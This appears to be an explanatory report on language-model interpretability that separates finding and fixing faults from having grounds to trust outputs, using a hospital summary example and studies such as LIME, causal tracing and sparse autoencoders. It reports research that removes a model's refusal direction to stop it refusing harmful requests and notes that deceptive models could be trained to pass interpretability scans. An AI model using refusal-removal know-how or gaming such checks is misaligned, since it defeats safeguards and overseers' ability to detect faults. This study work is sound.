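# LLM interpretability: debuggability, trustability and why the two are conflated

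## Two questions about a language model: why it failed, and whether to rely on it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that training adjusts automatically, so nobody writes the rules it follows or can simply read them off afterwards. In this report, interpretability research means the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causal steps in that computation. Researchers claim that this work should help engineers find and repair a model's faults, and that it should also give people good grounds to rely on outputs they have not checked.

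An invented case shows how different these benefits can be. A hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records. In summarising the record of a man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the model lists warfarin, a blood thinner, among his medicines, though he has never taken it and the record does not mention it. A doctor who believed the summary might withhold another drug because it is dangerous to combine with warfarin. A nurse happens to notice the mistake. The engineers now want to know what inside the model produced "warfarin" and what change would stop it, while the man's doctor wants to know whether she can rely on the next summary without reading the record.

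Milder versions of this occur in research tests and in real hospitals. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, a test on made-up patient records, a clinician found that a model's summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason for a larger dose of metformin. According to the record, the dose went up because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which staff at Stanford's hospitals routinely use to question a language model about a real patient's record. They most often asked for summaries, which contained an estimated average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record, like the warfarin) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict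 the record).

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot of a different Stanford tool. Physicians' feedback on 100 summaries put omissions at 25%, inaccuracies at 20% and hallucinations at 2%. These results look better than those of Shah and colleagues, who tested another tool and compared claims with the record, while the pilot counted what physicians reported. Some of the gap may be errors that physicians missed.

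### What the engineers want and what the doctor wants

Suppose the engineers find the cause. Whenever a record mentions atrial fibrillation, an internal pattern for that diagnosis makes the model more likely to write "warfarin", because the two terms often appeared together in the training text. In this record, that effect outweighed the actual list of medicines. The engineers weaken the connection and the false entry disappears. They still have to check that the model reports warfarin for patients who take it, since many patients with atrial fibrillation do, and leaving it out is also dangerous. Debuggability is how far engineers can trace a fault to a cause inside the model and remove that cause without creating new faults. A filter that deletes any drug missing from the record would also have caught this error, but without removing its cause.

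*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research agenda for automating the whole sequence, but the finished system does not exist. In the paper's example, a family doctor disputes a diagnosis because the model has assumed iron deficiency, which does not fit this patient. A software agent would turn the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, locate the parts responsible, compare several edits and apply one. It would then test for side effects, because the model must still consider iron deficiency in other patients.

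The doctor in the hospital has a different problem. She must decide whether to rely on a new patient's summary, in which nobody has found an error yet. Trustability is how far someone has good grounds to rely on outputs they have not checked. If she reads the whole record before acting, she does not need to trust the summary, and hospitals currently lean towards this solution. Stanford's training video for ChatEHR stressed that users must verify outputs before basing decisions on them. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the New York hospital system links each fact in a summary to the note it came from. The links make checking quicker but do not show whether a doctor could safely skip it.

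Trustability is valuable because checking a model's output takes time. Physicians in the discharge pilot thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but the logged saving was three minutes at most. April Liang, a co-author of the study, estimates that she needs 15 to 30 minutes to write such a summary herself, so a draft that needed no checking would save several times as much time as one that does.

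Whether a doctor has good grounds for relying on a model also depends on how much of its text the doctor accepts at once without checking. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a manual evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes, of which 1.47% contained hallucinations. If such errors fell independently, a note of 40 sentences would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, so the same note would have roughly a 23% chance of containing a serious one. The 1.47% rate pools 18 experimental set-ups, so it doesn't describe any particular hospital's tool, but it shows why a small error rate per sentence can be a poor reason to leave a whole document unread.

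A model can be debuggable without being trustable. Suppose the engineers find the cause of the warfarin error and remove the false entry without affecting the true ones, but the same model also leaves allergies out of one summary in ten, and nobody has looked into why. Debugging starts from a fault that someone has noticed, while the doctor worries mostly about faults that no one has noticed. Even if the engineers could trace every reported error within an hour, she would have weak grounds for relying on tonight's summary as long as new kinds of error kept appearing. Each repair makes the model more reliable on the cases it covers, but it may not show how reliable the model is on other cases.

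A doctor can also have good grounds to rely on a model whose errors nobody can explain. Suppose the hospital buys another model, and over a year its pharmacists check the model's summaries against the records of 20,000 patients like those on its wards and find a wrong drug in only four summaries. Nobody knows why the model does so well, and when a fifth error appears, the engineers will not know where to start looking for the cause. The doctor still has good grounds to rely on the model's medicine lists for similar patients.

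### Trust, trustworthiness and the trust contract

The doctor may rely on a bad summary because she is tired, so her reliance is a fact about her, not about the summary. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) builds on this point to separate trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that a person has when she believes a model can do what she expects of it and accepts the risk of harm if it cannot. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, which has it if it can in fact do what she expects. People trust some models that are not trustworthy and ignore others that are. Trust in this sense requires risk, so a study that asks volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

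Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they suggest measuring how much people trust the model, changing how good it really is, by handicapping it or replacing it with something that is always right, and then measuring trust again. If the hospital quietly installed a much worse model behind the same tidy page layout and the doctor's trust did not change, the layout had been producing that trust. They cite an earlier study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

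Under this definition, a doctor who trusts the hospital's excellent second model because she likes its typeface has unwarranted trust, even though she will come to no harm. She would trust a bad successor just as readily. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the system is, and matches because it responds to that reliability. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and warranted distrust is useful. A doctor who knows that the first model leaves out allergies can look those up herself and still use the rest of the page.

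*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) defines trust without this condition, as end users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. The tidy layout succeeds by that measure. Barez sets a much stricter standard, under which an explanation fails if it leads users to trust a wrong answer. He judges explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. The stricter standard is plainly the right one for a hospital.

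"Can I trust this model?" is also an incomplete question. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in AI is always trust in a contract, an often unspoken statement of what the model will do and on which kinds of input. The hospital's contract could be that, for adult inpatients with typed notes, the summary lists every medicine in the record and no others. The pharmacists' year of checking supports relying on the model for that, but not for its account of allergies or its summaries of children's records. The contract also doesn't cover whether the medicines suit the patient.

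A poor model can still be trusted under a narrower contract. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin toss. An explanation then reveals that it is right more often about some kinds of case than others. The classifier's accuracy hasn't changed, but users now know when to believe it, so their trust in those cases is warranted. Looking inside the model may not be necessary, though, because a test that scores each kind of case separately could reveal the same pattern.

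Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes of warranted trust, using human doctors as an example. Trust is intrinsic when a patient trusts a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her conclusions. This requires the patient to understand the doctor's true reasoning and to have some prior idea of what good reasoning looks like, so a layperson gains little from a perfectly transparent model if the task is beyond her. Trust is extrinsic when it rests on the doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. This kind of trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it, which must use cases like those the doctor will face.

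An engineer's report on a model's internals does not fit neatly into either category. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field mainly produces insights for researchers and developers, and does not directly address end users. The hospital doctor will never examine the model herself. If she trusts it because an engineer has examined it and assures her that its reasoning is sound, she is relying on expert opinion, which Jacovi and colleagues class as an extrinsic source of trust.

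### What the tools take in and give out

Engineers have a small set of tools for looking inside a model, and all of them start from activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. The model splits the text into words or parts of words and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every piece. A researcher can put in a text, such as the patient's record, and get these lists out, but nobody can interpret them directly.

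A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers interpret as representing a concept. It is usually a direction, meaning a particular mix of activations that grows stronger when the concept is present. Single neurons, the model's smallest computing units, seldom work as features. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A researcher might collect activations from many texts, some about blood thinners and some not, hoping to find a "blood thinner" direction and measure its strength in any new sentence. Williams and colleagues warn that the field also uses "feature" for the thing in the world that the pattern represents, which can cause confusion.

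A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that produces features without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. The researcher feeds it many activations, usually from one layer, and trains it to reconstruct each one using only a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where the first term is the squared difference between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, on the total strength a of the entries in use. For any new text, the trained autoencoder produces a short list of active entries, which the researcher still has to name. The reconstruction is imperfect, and Zhang and colleagues caution that small errors may accumulate until the reconstructed activations no longer behave like the originals.

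A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A researcher trains it on labeled activations, for instance from summaries in which each drug is marked "in the record" or "not in the record", and then scores it on new cases. A good score means that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The activations might well encode that warfarin is missing from the record while the model writes "warfarin" anyway.

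Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. The researcher chooses the direction and its strength, then compares the resulting text with the original. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal, sentiment and truth among the behaviours and concepts for which researchers have found such directions. In the hospital, engineers might subtract the "blood thinner" direction and check whether warfarin disappears from the summary, and what else disappears with it.

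A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that, according to the researcher, carries out one task. To find it, the researcher chooses a text that triggers the behaviour, a minimally altered text that does not, and a measure of the difference, then blocks or swaps connections and keeps those that affect the result. These connections form a wiring diagram. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reproduce one for how GPT-2-Medium, a small early model, completes "The official language of France is" with "French". If the diagram is faithful, the listed connections preserve the behaviour even when all the others are blocked. The diagram holds for the chosen behaviour, texts and measure, so a circuit for warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation may have no bearing on how an antibiotic gets into another patient's summary.

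## Why the two goals are run together

Researchers used the word "interpretability" for several different aims well before today's language models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) surveyed machine learning papers and found that few authors defined the word. Some wanted people to trust a model. Others wanted to use it to learn about causes, to know whether it would still work in new conditions, to give human decision-makers more information, or to check that its decisions were fair. Lipton also asked whether the word meant "a low-level mechanistic understanding" of a model, which is closest to what the hospital's engineers need.

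"Trust" was just as vague. If it means confidence that a model performs well, Lipton noted, then a sufficiently accurate model doesn't need to be interpretable. It could also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. Someone who hands over control should care about which cases the model gets wrong, as well as how many. Handing over control adds no errors if the model fails only where people would also fail, but a model that fails on cases people find easy, such as whether a drug appears in a record, still needs supervision.

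According to Lipton, people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. A score can miss unfairness, a change in conditions or a badly chosen training goal, so "interpretability" came to mean the remedy for all three. Lipton advised defining the term before claiming that a model is interpretable. He also advised anyone who explains a model's decisions after the fact to state a goal and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

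### The wolf and the husky

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), one of the papers Lipton cited on trust, shows how easily the two goals merge. It introduced LIME, a tool that explains individual decisions of any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Ribeiro and his colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to act on a single prediction and whether to deploy a model at all, and they called both "trust".

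To explain why a model labelled a photo "wolf", LIME divides the photo into patches and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple weighted sum, g, that approximates the model, f, near the original photo. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where z is an altered copy, z′ records which patches are visible, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The sum can use only a limited number of patches, and the ones with the largest weights form the explanation. LIME does not use the model's activations. Lipton classed it as a post-hoc explanation, a kind that can be useful without revealing how a model works.

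For their wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it answered "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photos with LIME's explanations.

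Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background. The explanations seem to have helped the students find the fault, but a second look at the photos may have been enough for some of them, and there was no comparison group that looked twice without explanations.

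The experiment is much weaker evidence about trust. The classifier was bad by design, so distrust was always the right answer, and a student who distrusted any model that came with an explanation would have scored perfectly. A test of whether explanations lead to warranted trust would also have needed a good wolf classifier, to see whether students trusted it more after seeing its explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues claimed that explanations can raise trust, but did not test this on anyone. Google's image model had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME showed that the fretboard was responsible. They wrote that such an explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even when the model's top answer is wrong, because it shows that the model is not behaving unreasonably. A similar explanation would probably not increase a doctor's trust in a model that had made an understandable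 mistake in a list of medicines.

The snow example has since become a story about trust. In a public talk reported by UC Irvine, Singh used the wolf classifier to illustrate the questions of how people can trust a model's predictions, understand its behaviour and correct its mistakes. In that account, a student made a classifier in a few hours and it seemed to work at first, whereas the paper describes one that the researchers built to fail.

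### Where the confusion comes from

People merge the two goals partly because the same tool can serve both. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first relied on coincidental patterns in the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training examples and almost always in posts about atheism. The researchers removed many such words before training the second. The first classifier did better on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on ordinary web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations from both, and most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. The highlighted words helped them decide which model to rely on, and an engineer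 could use the same words to decide what to remove.

Authors therefore tend to mention the benefits together. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a study of how uncertain LIME's own explanations are, lists increasing users' trust and debugging errors in a single sentence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two goals in its definition of understanding a network's decision-making, which is being able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Because of that "or", a team that could remove the warfarin error but could not predict anything about tomorrow's summaries would count as understanding the model.

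Debugging can also look like a way of building trust because finding a fault changes how much people should trust a model, though it usually means they should trust it less, as it did for the students. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die and rated those with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma had died less often in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of it. A doctor who learns this should stop relying on the model for patients with asthma, and may well wonder whether its other predictions also reflect how doctors treated the patients in the data.

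Experience with ordinary software also adds to the confusion, because people expect a program they can read to be safer than one they cannot. A reviewer can find the line that calculates a dose and check the conditions under which it runs. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network as the same three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) goes further by presenting interpretability as making sure that people understand what systems are doing "before we trust them to act in the world".

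The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. Even readable programs have bugs, and programmers at least wrote and named the parts of those programs. Sharkey and colleagues report that a neural network does not divide naturally into its neurons, layers or attention heads (the components that move information between words). Researchers have to work out what the parts are before they can read them, and they may miss some.

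People in different jobs also use the same word for different needs. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations, some of which already used explanations of individual predictions. Executives saw explanations as necessary for meeting their organisation's AI principles, and one research scientist said that "higher-ups" had marketed explainability internally. Engineers wanted to debug their models. Explanations for end users were supposed to show that the model was trustworthy, and regulators might require explanations for people affected by a decision.

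In practice, engineers were the main users. Of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, five served engineers and three served specialists such as loan officers. None served the people affected by the decisions, such as loan applicants. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to one AI non-profit, and the interviews predate the spread of language models, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. But *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, reports that earlier research found engineers use these tools mainly for debugging and development. It also cites interviews at the BBC, whose written policies endorsed explainability while its teams interpreted the term differently.

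The word "trust" is also ambiguous. In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people who supply, adapt or buy language models. They found trust in particular models, but also in the companies behind them and in the technology generally. A circuit diagram of a model gives people little reason to trust the company behind it. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues also write that many industry guidelines seem to conflate trust with trustworthiness.

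Finally, it is probably easier to win support for trustability than for debuggability, because governments and voters care whether armies and hospitals can rely on AI, while repairing faults mostly interests engineers. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists argues for government support by pointing to the growing demand for AI in military work, intelligence and major industries. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, observe that policymakers and the public tend to assume interpretability would be good, while experts argue over its value.

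Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review on behalf of a funder, Schmidt Sciences. In the introduction, they say that understanding a model's mechanisms would "facilitate trust in AI systems" and so allow their use in safety-critical settings. However, the concrete goals they list for the field are monitoring, modifying, predicting and improving models, and extracting knowledge from them. Trust is not on the list, and the closest item is predicting how a model will act in new situations. Researchers may talk about trust to win funding, or they may simply believe that it will follow from the other goals.

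### Diagnosis and limits on error in Amodei's essay

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, calls for more work on interpretability before AI becomes much more powerful. He promises in some sentences that a scan of the model would find problems (diagnosis), and in others that people could know what a model will not do (a limit on error).

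| Amodei's wording | Kind of promise | How firmly he puts it |
|---|---|---|
| "reliably detect most model problems" | Diagnosis | Anthropic's goal for 2027 |
| "diagnose problems in even very advanced AI" | Diagnosis | He would "bet strongly" on it within 5–10 years |
| "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues" | Diagnosis | A "long-run aspiration" |
| "set bounds on the range of possible errors" | Limit on error | Interpretability "could greatly improve" the ability to do this; no date |
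| "systematically block all jailbreaks" (tricks that get round a model's safety rules) | Limit on error | "might be able to"; no date |

The dates and the bet all concern diagnosis. A scan that detected most problems would be very useful to engineers, but it would miss some, and a limit on error has to cover those too. Anyone who promises that a hospital's summaries will almost never contain an invented drug has to account for causes of such errors that nobody has found yet.

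Amodei's evidence is also about finding and changing things in models. At Anthropic, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He describes no experiment in which anyone set a limit on a model's errors. He reports that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, they had found about 3% at most.

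In Amodei's essay, the word "trust" occurs only in a footnote, where he says that people cannot trust a model's reports about its own wellbeing. Readers who take the essay as a promise of trustworthy AI are inferring it, although his sentence about bounds on error encourages that reading. That sentence is about financial and safety-critical uses, where companies avoid AI because a few mistakes could do great harm.

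Another footnote shows that the two aims can conflict. Amodei, who thinks that outward behaviour is poor evidence about a model that may be deceptive, wants interpretability to work like a test set, a collection of examples that developers keep out of training so that they can measure fairly what a model has learned. If they train a model directly to look good on an interpretability scan, the scan stops being independent evidence. Consulting it too often while deciding what to change also gradually makes it less reliable as evidence. In the main text, however, he compares using interpretability to a doctor ordering an MRI, prescribing a drug and then ordering another MRI to check progress. Every repair that engineers base on the scan makes a later clean scan slightly less convincing, so they cannot use it freely for debugging and still rely on it as a check.

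### The wording of two official texts

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), as reproduced by AGORA, links debuggability to trustability. It says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This can make the model's behaviour hard to predict, which in turn can make AI difficult to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The passage starts with debugging a single output and ends with whether to trust the system enough to use it. The plan states both links only as possibilities, and it gives no evidence that explaining single outputs would make a model predictable.

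*America's AI Action Plan* does not rely on interpretability alone for reliability, though. Its official summary lists evaluations as a separate item, and the full text describes them as the way the industry assesses "the performance and reliability of AI systems". The plan also names distrust as one reason why critical sectors such as healthcare are slow to adopt AI. Its recommendations on that point include test sites, national standards and measurements of productivity, but not interpretability.

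Some readers of the Plan combine the two ideas again. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated version from an American security think tank, Caleb Withers writes that AI systems have great potential for military and intelligence work "if they are reliable". He then welcomes the Plan for recognising that the national security agencies should create demand for "interpretable, controllable, and robust systems". An interpretable system is not necessarily reliable, though he may well be right to want all of these properties.

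The European Union's AI Act separates the two aims more clearly. *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". "Interpret" here means making sense of an output, which may not require any knowledge of the computation behind it. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that might affect them. They must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could apparently comply with this list even if its system had no such ability, but not without accuracy figures.

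Article 13 requires test results and does not contain the word "trust". Balayn and colleagues point out that the original proposal for the Act did name trust as an objective, on the assumption that rules about what systems can do would make people trust them more. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, providers must meet the article's duties from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from August 2028 for others. Meeting the transparency duties does not indicate that a system or its output is lawful, according to a passage of the Act quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

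### How repair can make a model more reliable

Other works also treat the aims as separate. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats debugging, understanding and gaining people's trust as different goals, and recommends judging an explanation by the goal it is meant to serve. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists how to steer language models and when to trust them as separate questions.

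The two aims are nonetheless related. A model with fewer faults is usually more reliable, so a method that helps engineers remove faults can help produce a system that deserves trust. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with the flawed religion classifier. They asked ten online workers to mark words in LIME's explanations that the classifier should ignore, then retrained a separate version for each worker without those words. Five new people reviewed each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more reviewed each of the next fifty, producing 250 final classifiers. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per final classifier. Average accuracy on the religious web pages rose, even though the workers had never seen those pages and knew nothing about machine learning.

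The workers could do this because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. It would be harder to spot an irrelevant feature in a model that reads medical records, and harder still if the feature had no obvious name. To find out whether the repairs had worked, Ribeiro and colleagues had to test the new classifiers on 1,638 web pages that had played no part in the training or the repairs. The version the researchers had cleaned themselves classified 69.0% of the pages correctly, up from 57.3%, but it still got about three in ten wrong. Someone who knew only that engineers had found the cause of the fault and removed it could easily have expected far better accuracy.

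## The view that interpretability is for debugging, and how well it repairs models

One way to avoid conflating debugging with trust is to give up trust as a goal of interpretability research. On this view, the research exists to help engineers find and repair faults, and a doctor deciding whether to rely on a summary should look for other evidence. The view is attractive partly because engineers can do useful work with partial knowledge. To stop the false warfarin entry, they need to understand what produces it, but not how the model handles allergies. They also seem to find out quickly whether they were right, because the entry either disappears or stays. And engineers were already the main users of explanation tools in the deployments that Bhatt and colleagues listed.

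Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Eric Ho, compares fixing language models to debugging ordinary software. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Programmers can use a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when a program failed. Ho writes that developers of language models have no equivalent and simply retrain the model on different data. He wants tools that would trace bad behaviour to specific parts of the model and its training data, even when the behaviour occurs in a single conversation.

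### Locating, changing and certifying

Neel Somani argues that interpretability should aim at debuggability. He divides debugging into localization, intervention and certification, each of which requires more knowledge of the model than the one before.

Localization means identifying the mechanism responsible for a fault. The hospital's engineers believe that an internal pattern for atrial fibrillation makes the model write "warfarin". Somani would ask them to search a defined set of inputs for two kinds of counterexample: errors that occur when the pattern is inactive, and correct summaries written when it is active. Suppose the pattern is inactive for a patient with a blood clot in the leg and a normal heartbeat, but the summary still wrongly lists warfarin. The pattern is then at most one cause of the error. If the pattern is also strongly active for many patients whose summaries are correct,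 it must need some further condition to cause the error, such as a very long record.

Intervention means changing the mechanism in a predictable way. The engineers weaken the connection between the diagnosis and the drug. To meet Somani's standard, they must remove the false entry from every record in the defined set without damaging anything else in the set, including correct entries for warfarin and for apixaban, a newer blood thinner that may depend on the same connection.

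Certification means proving that the repaired model behaves as intended on every input in the set. The engineers might try to prove that, for any record of a certain form, the summary contains the word "warfarin" only if the record does. Testing cannot establish this even for 20-word records, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ of them. Somani therefore wants mathematical proofs, which he considers achievable in principle in sufficiently constrained settings. He does not hope to prove that a model will never produce anything harmful. He points out that programmers can prove that particular routines in the Chrome browser use memory safely, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

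Certification is a claim about trust, because it specifies what the model will do and on which inputs, which is what Jacovi and colleagues mean by a contract. A doctor who had the proof could rely on the summary for this one point without opening the record. In one respect, her grounds would be better than the pharmacists' year of checks, because the proof would also cover records that nobody had checked. So the most ambitious version of the debugging view itself promises trust, but under a very narrow contract. For example, a record that says "stopped warfarin in 2019" contains the word "warfarin", so a summary that listed warfarin as a current medicine would satisfy the proof and still mislead the doctor.

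Engineers have to meet other conditions long before they attempt a proof. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim that some internal part causes a fault is useful for debugging only if a test could show it to be wrong. This requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for success or failure. For example, the atrial fibrillation pattern should represent the same thing in a cardiologist's letter as in a nurse's note. The engineers should be able to estimate how many false entries will disappear if they halve its strength, and they should decide in advance which result would make them abandon the hypothesis.

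Lee and colleagues think many current interpretability claims fall short. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features can appear to control the same behaviour. They rate four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, on whether the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three standards, and sparse autoencoders fail outright on reproducibility.

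Lee and colleagues give a successful example from medical imaging. Some models first predict a list of concepts chosen by experts and then base their decision on those concepts. When experts edited the concepts that one such model had predicted from X-rays of knees with osteoarthritis, its performance improved significantly. But its designers had built it around concepts a doctor could read, and Lee and colleagues note that such lists do not transfer easily to other tasks. The hospital's engineers, by contrast, have to discover the concepts in a model that nobody designed to be readable.

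### Whether features are stable enough to repair

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on the same model may get different features, whereas programmers who open the same program see the same functions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one comparison, on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were shared. A feature that appears in one run but not another may still control the model's behaviour, so engineers can use it, but they have less reason to think it is one of the model's own parts.

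The text used to train an autoencoder matters too. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal cause of refusal in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Earlier work had shown that refusals depend largely on a single direction in the activations, so they knew roughly what they should find. Researchers obtain this direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder on web text and another on chatbot conversations, using 400 million words or parts of words for each.

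The autoencoder trained on conversations had a feature that closely matched the refusal direction. The one trained on web text did not, and needed more than 32 features to approximate the direction better than that single feature did. The researchers then removed each autoencoder's best refusal feature from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Removing the conversation feature stopped refusals more effectively than removing the web-text feature, and slightly more effectively than removing the original direction.

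Kissane and colleagues showed that an autoencoder trained on web text failed to isolate refusal. They used one small model and trained one autoencoder on each dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. Lee and colleagues incorrectly cite this work as a case in which a refusal feature found in chat data failed on web text.

The hospital's engineers could train the autoencoder on patient records, which should help with a fault they already know about. Kissane and colleagues had hoped that researchers could train an autoencoder once and use it for any task, but they now think this is much less likely. Without such a general tool, engineers will find it harder to look for unnoticed faults, because they may not know which texts to train the autoencoder on.

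### Finding a fact and changing it

A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was correct. An experiment on an earlier generation of models shows that engineers can remove the false entry by changing the part they blamed, even if that part did not cause it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They located each fact by a method called causal tracing. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the undisturbed run into one place in the disturbed run and measures how much of the probability returns:

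tracing effect = p(Seattle | noise, restored activations) − p(Seattle | noise)

A large effect suggests that the activations there carry the fact. The researchers then used ROME, which rewrites the weights of one layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit as (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before), where p is the probability of the new answer, so a score of 1 means the model gave that answer a probability of 1 after the edit.

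Edits did not work better in layers with larger tracing effects. In layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's edits scored 99% on average in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, so the first result alone might understate how useful tracing is. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is closer to what the hospital needs. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage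 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information built up in other layers. In the hospital, engineers might stop the false entry by changing a layer that had nothing to do with producing it. The repair would work even though their explanation of the error was wrong. That explanation would probably be a poor guide to which other patients were at risk.

The experiment used short factual statements and two models that are now old. Hase and colleagues think tracing answers a different question, about where information travels in the model, and do not conclude that it is worthless. They also think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

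### Steering compared with prompts and further training

A repair method also has to be compared with simpler ones. The hospital could add "list only medicines that appear in the record" to the model's instructions, or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of correct summaries). *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with both alternatives on two small versions of Google's Gemma 2.

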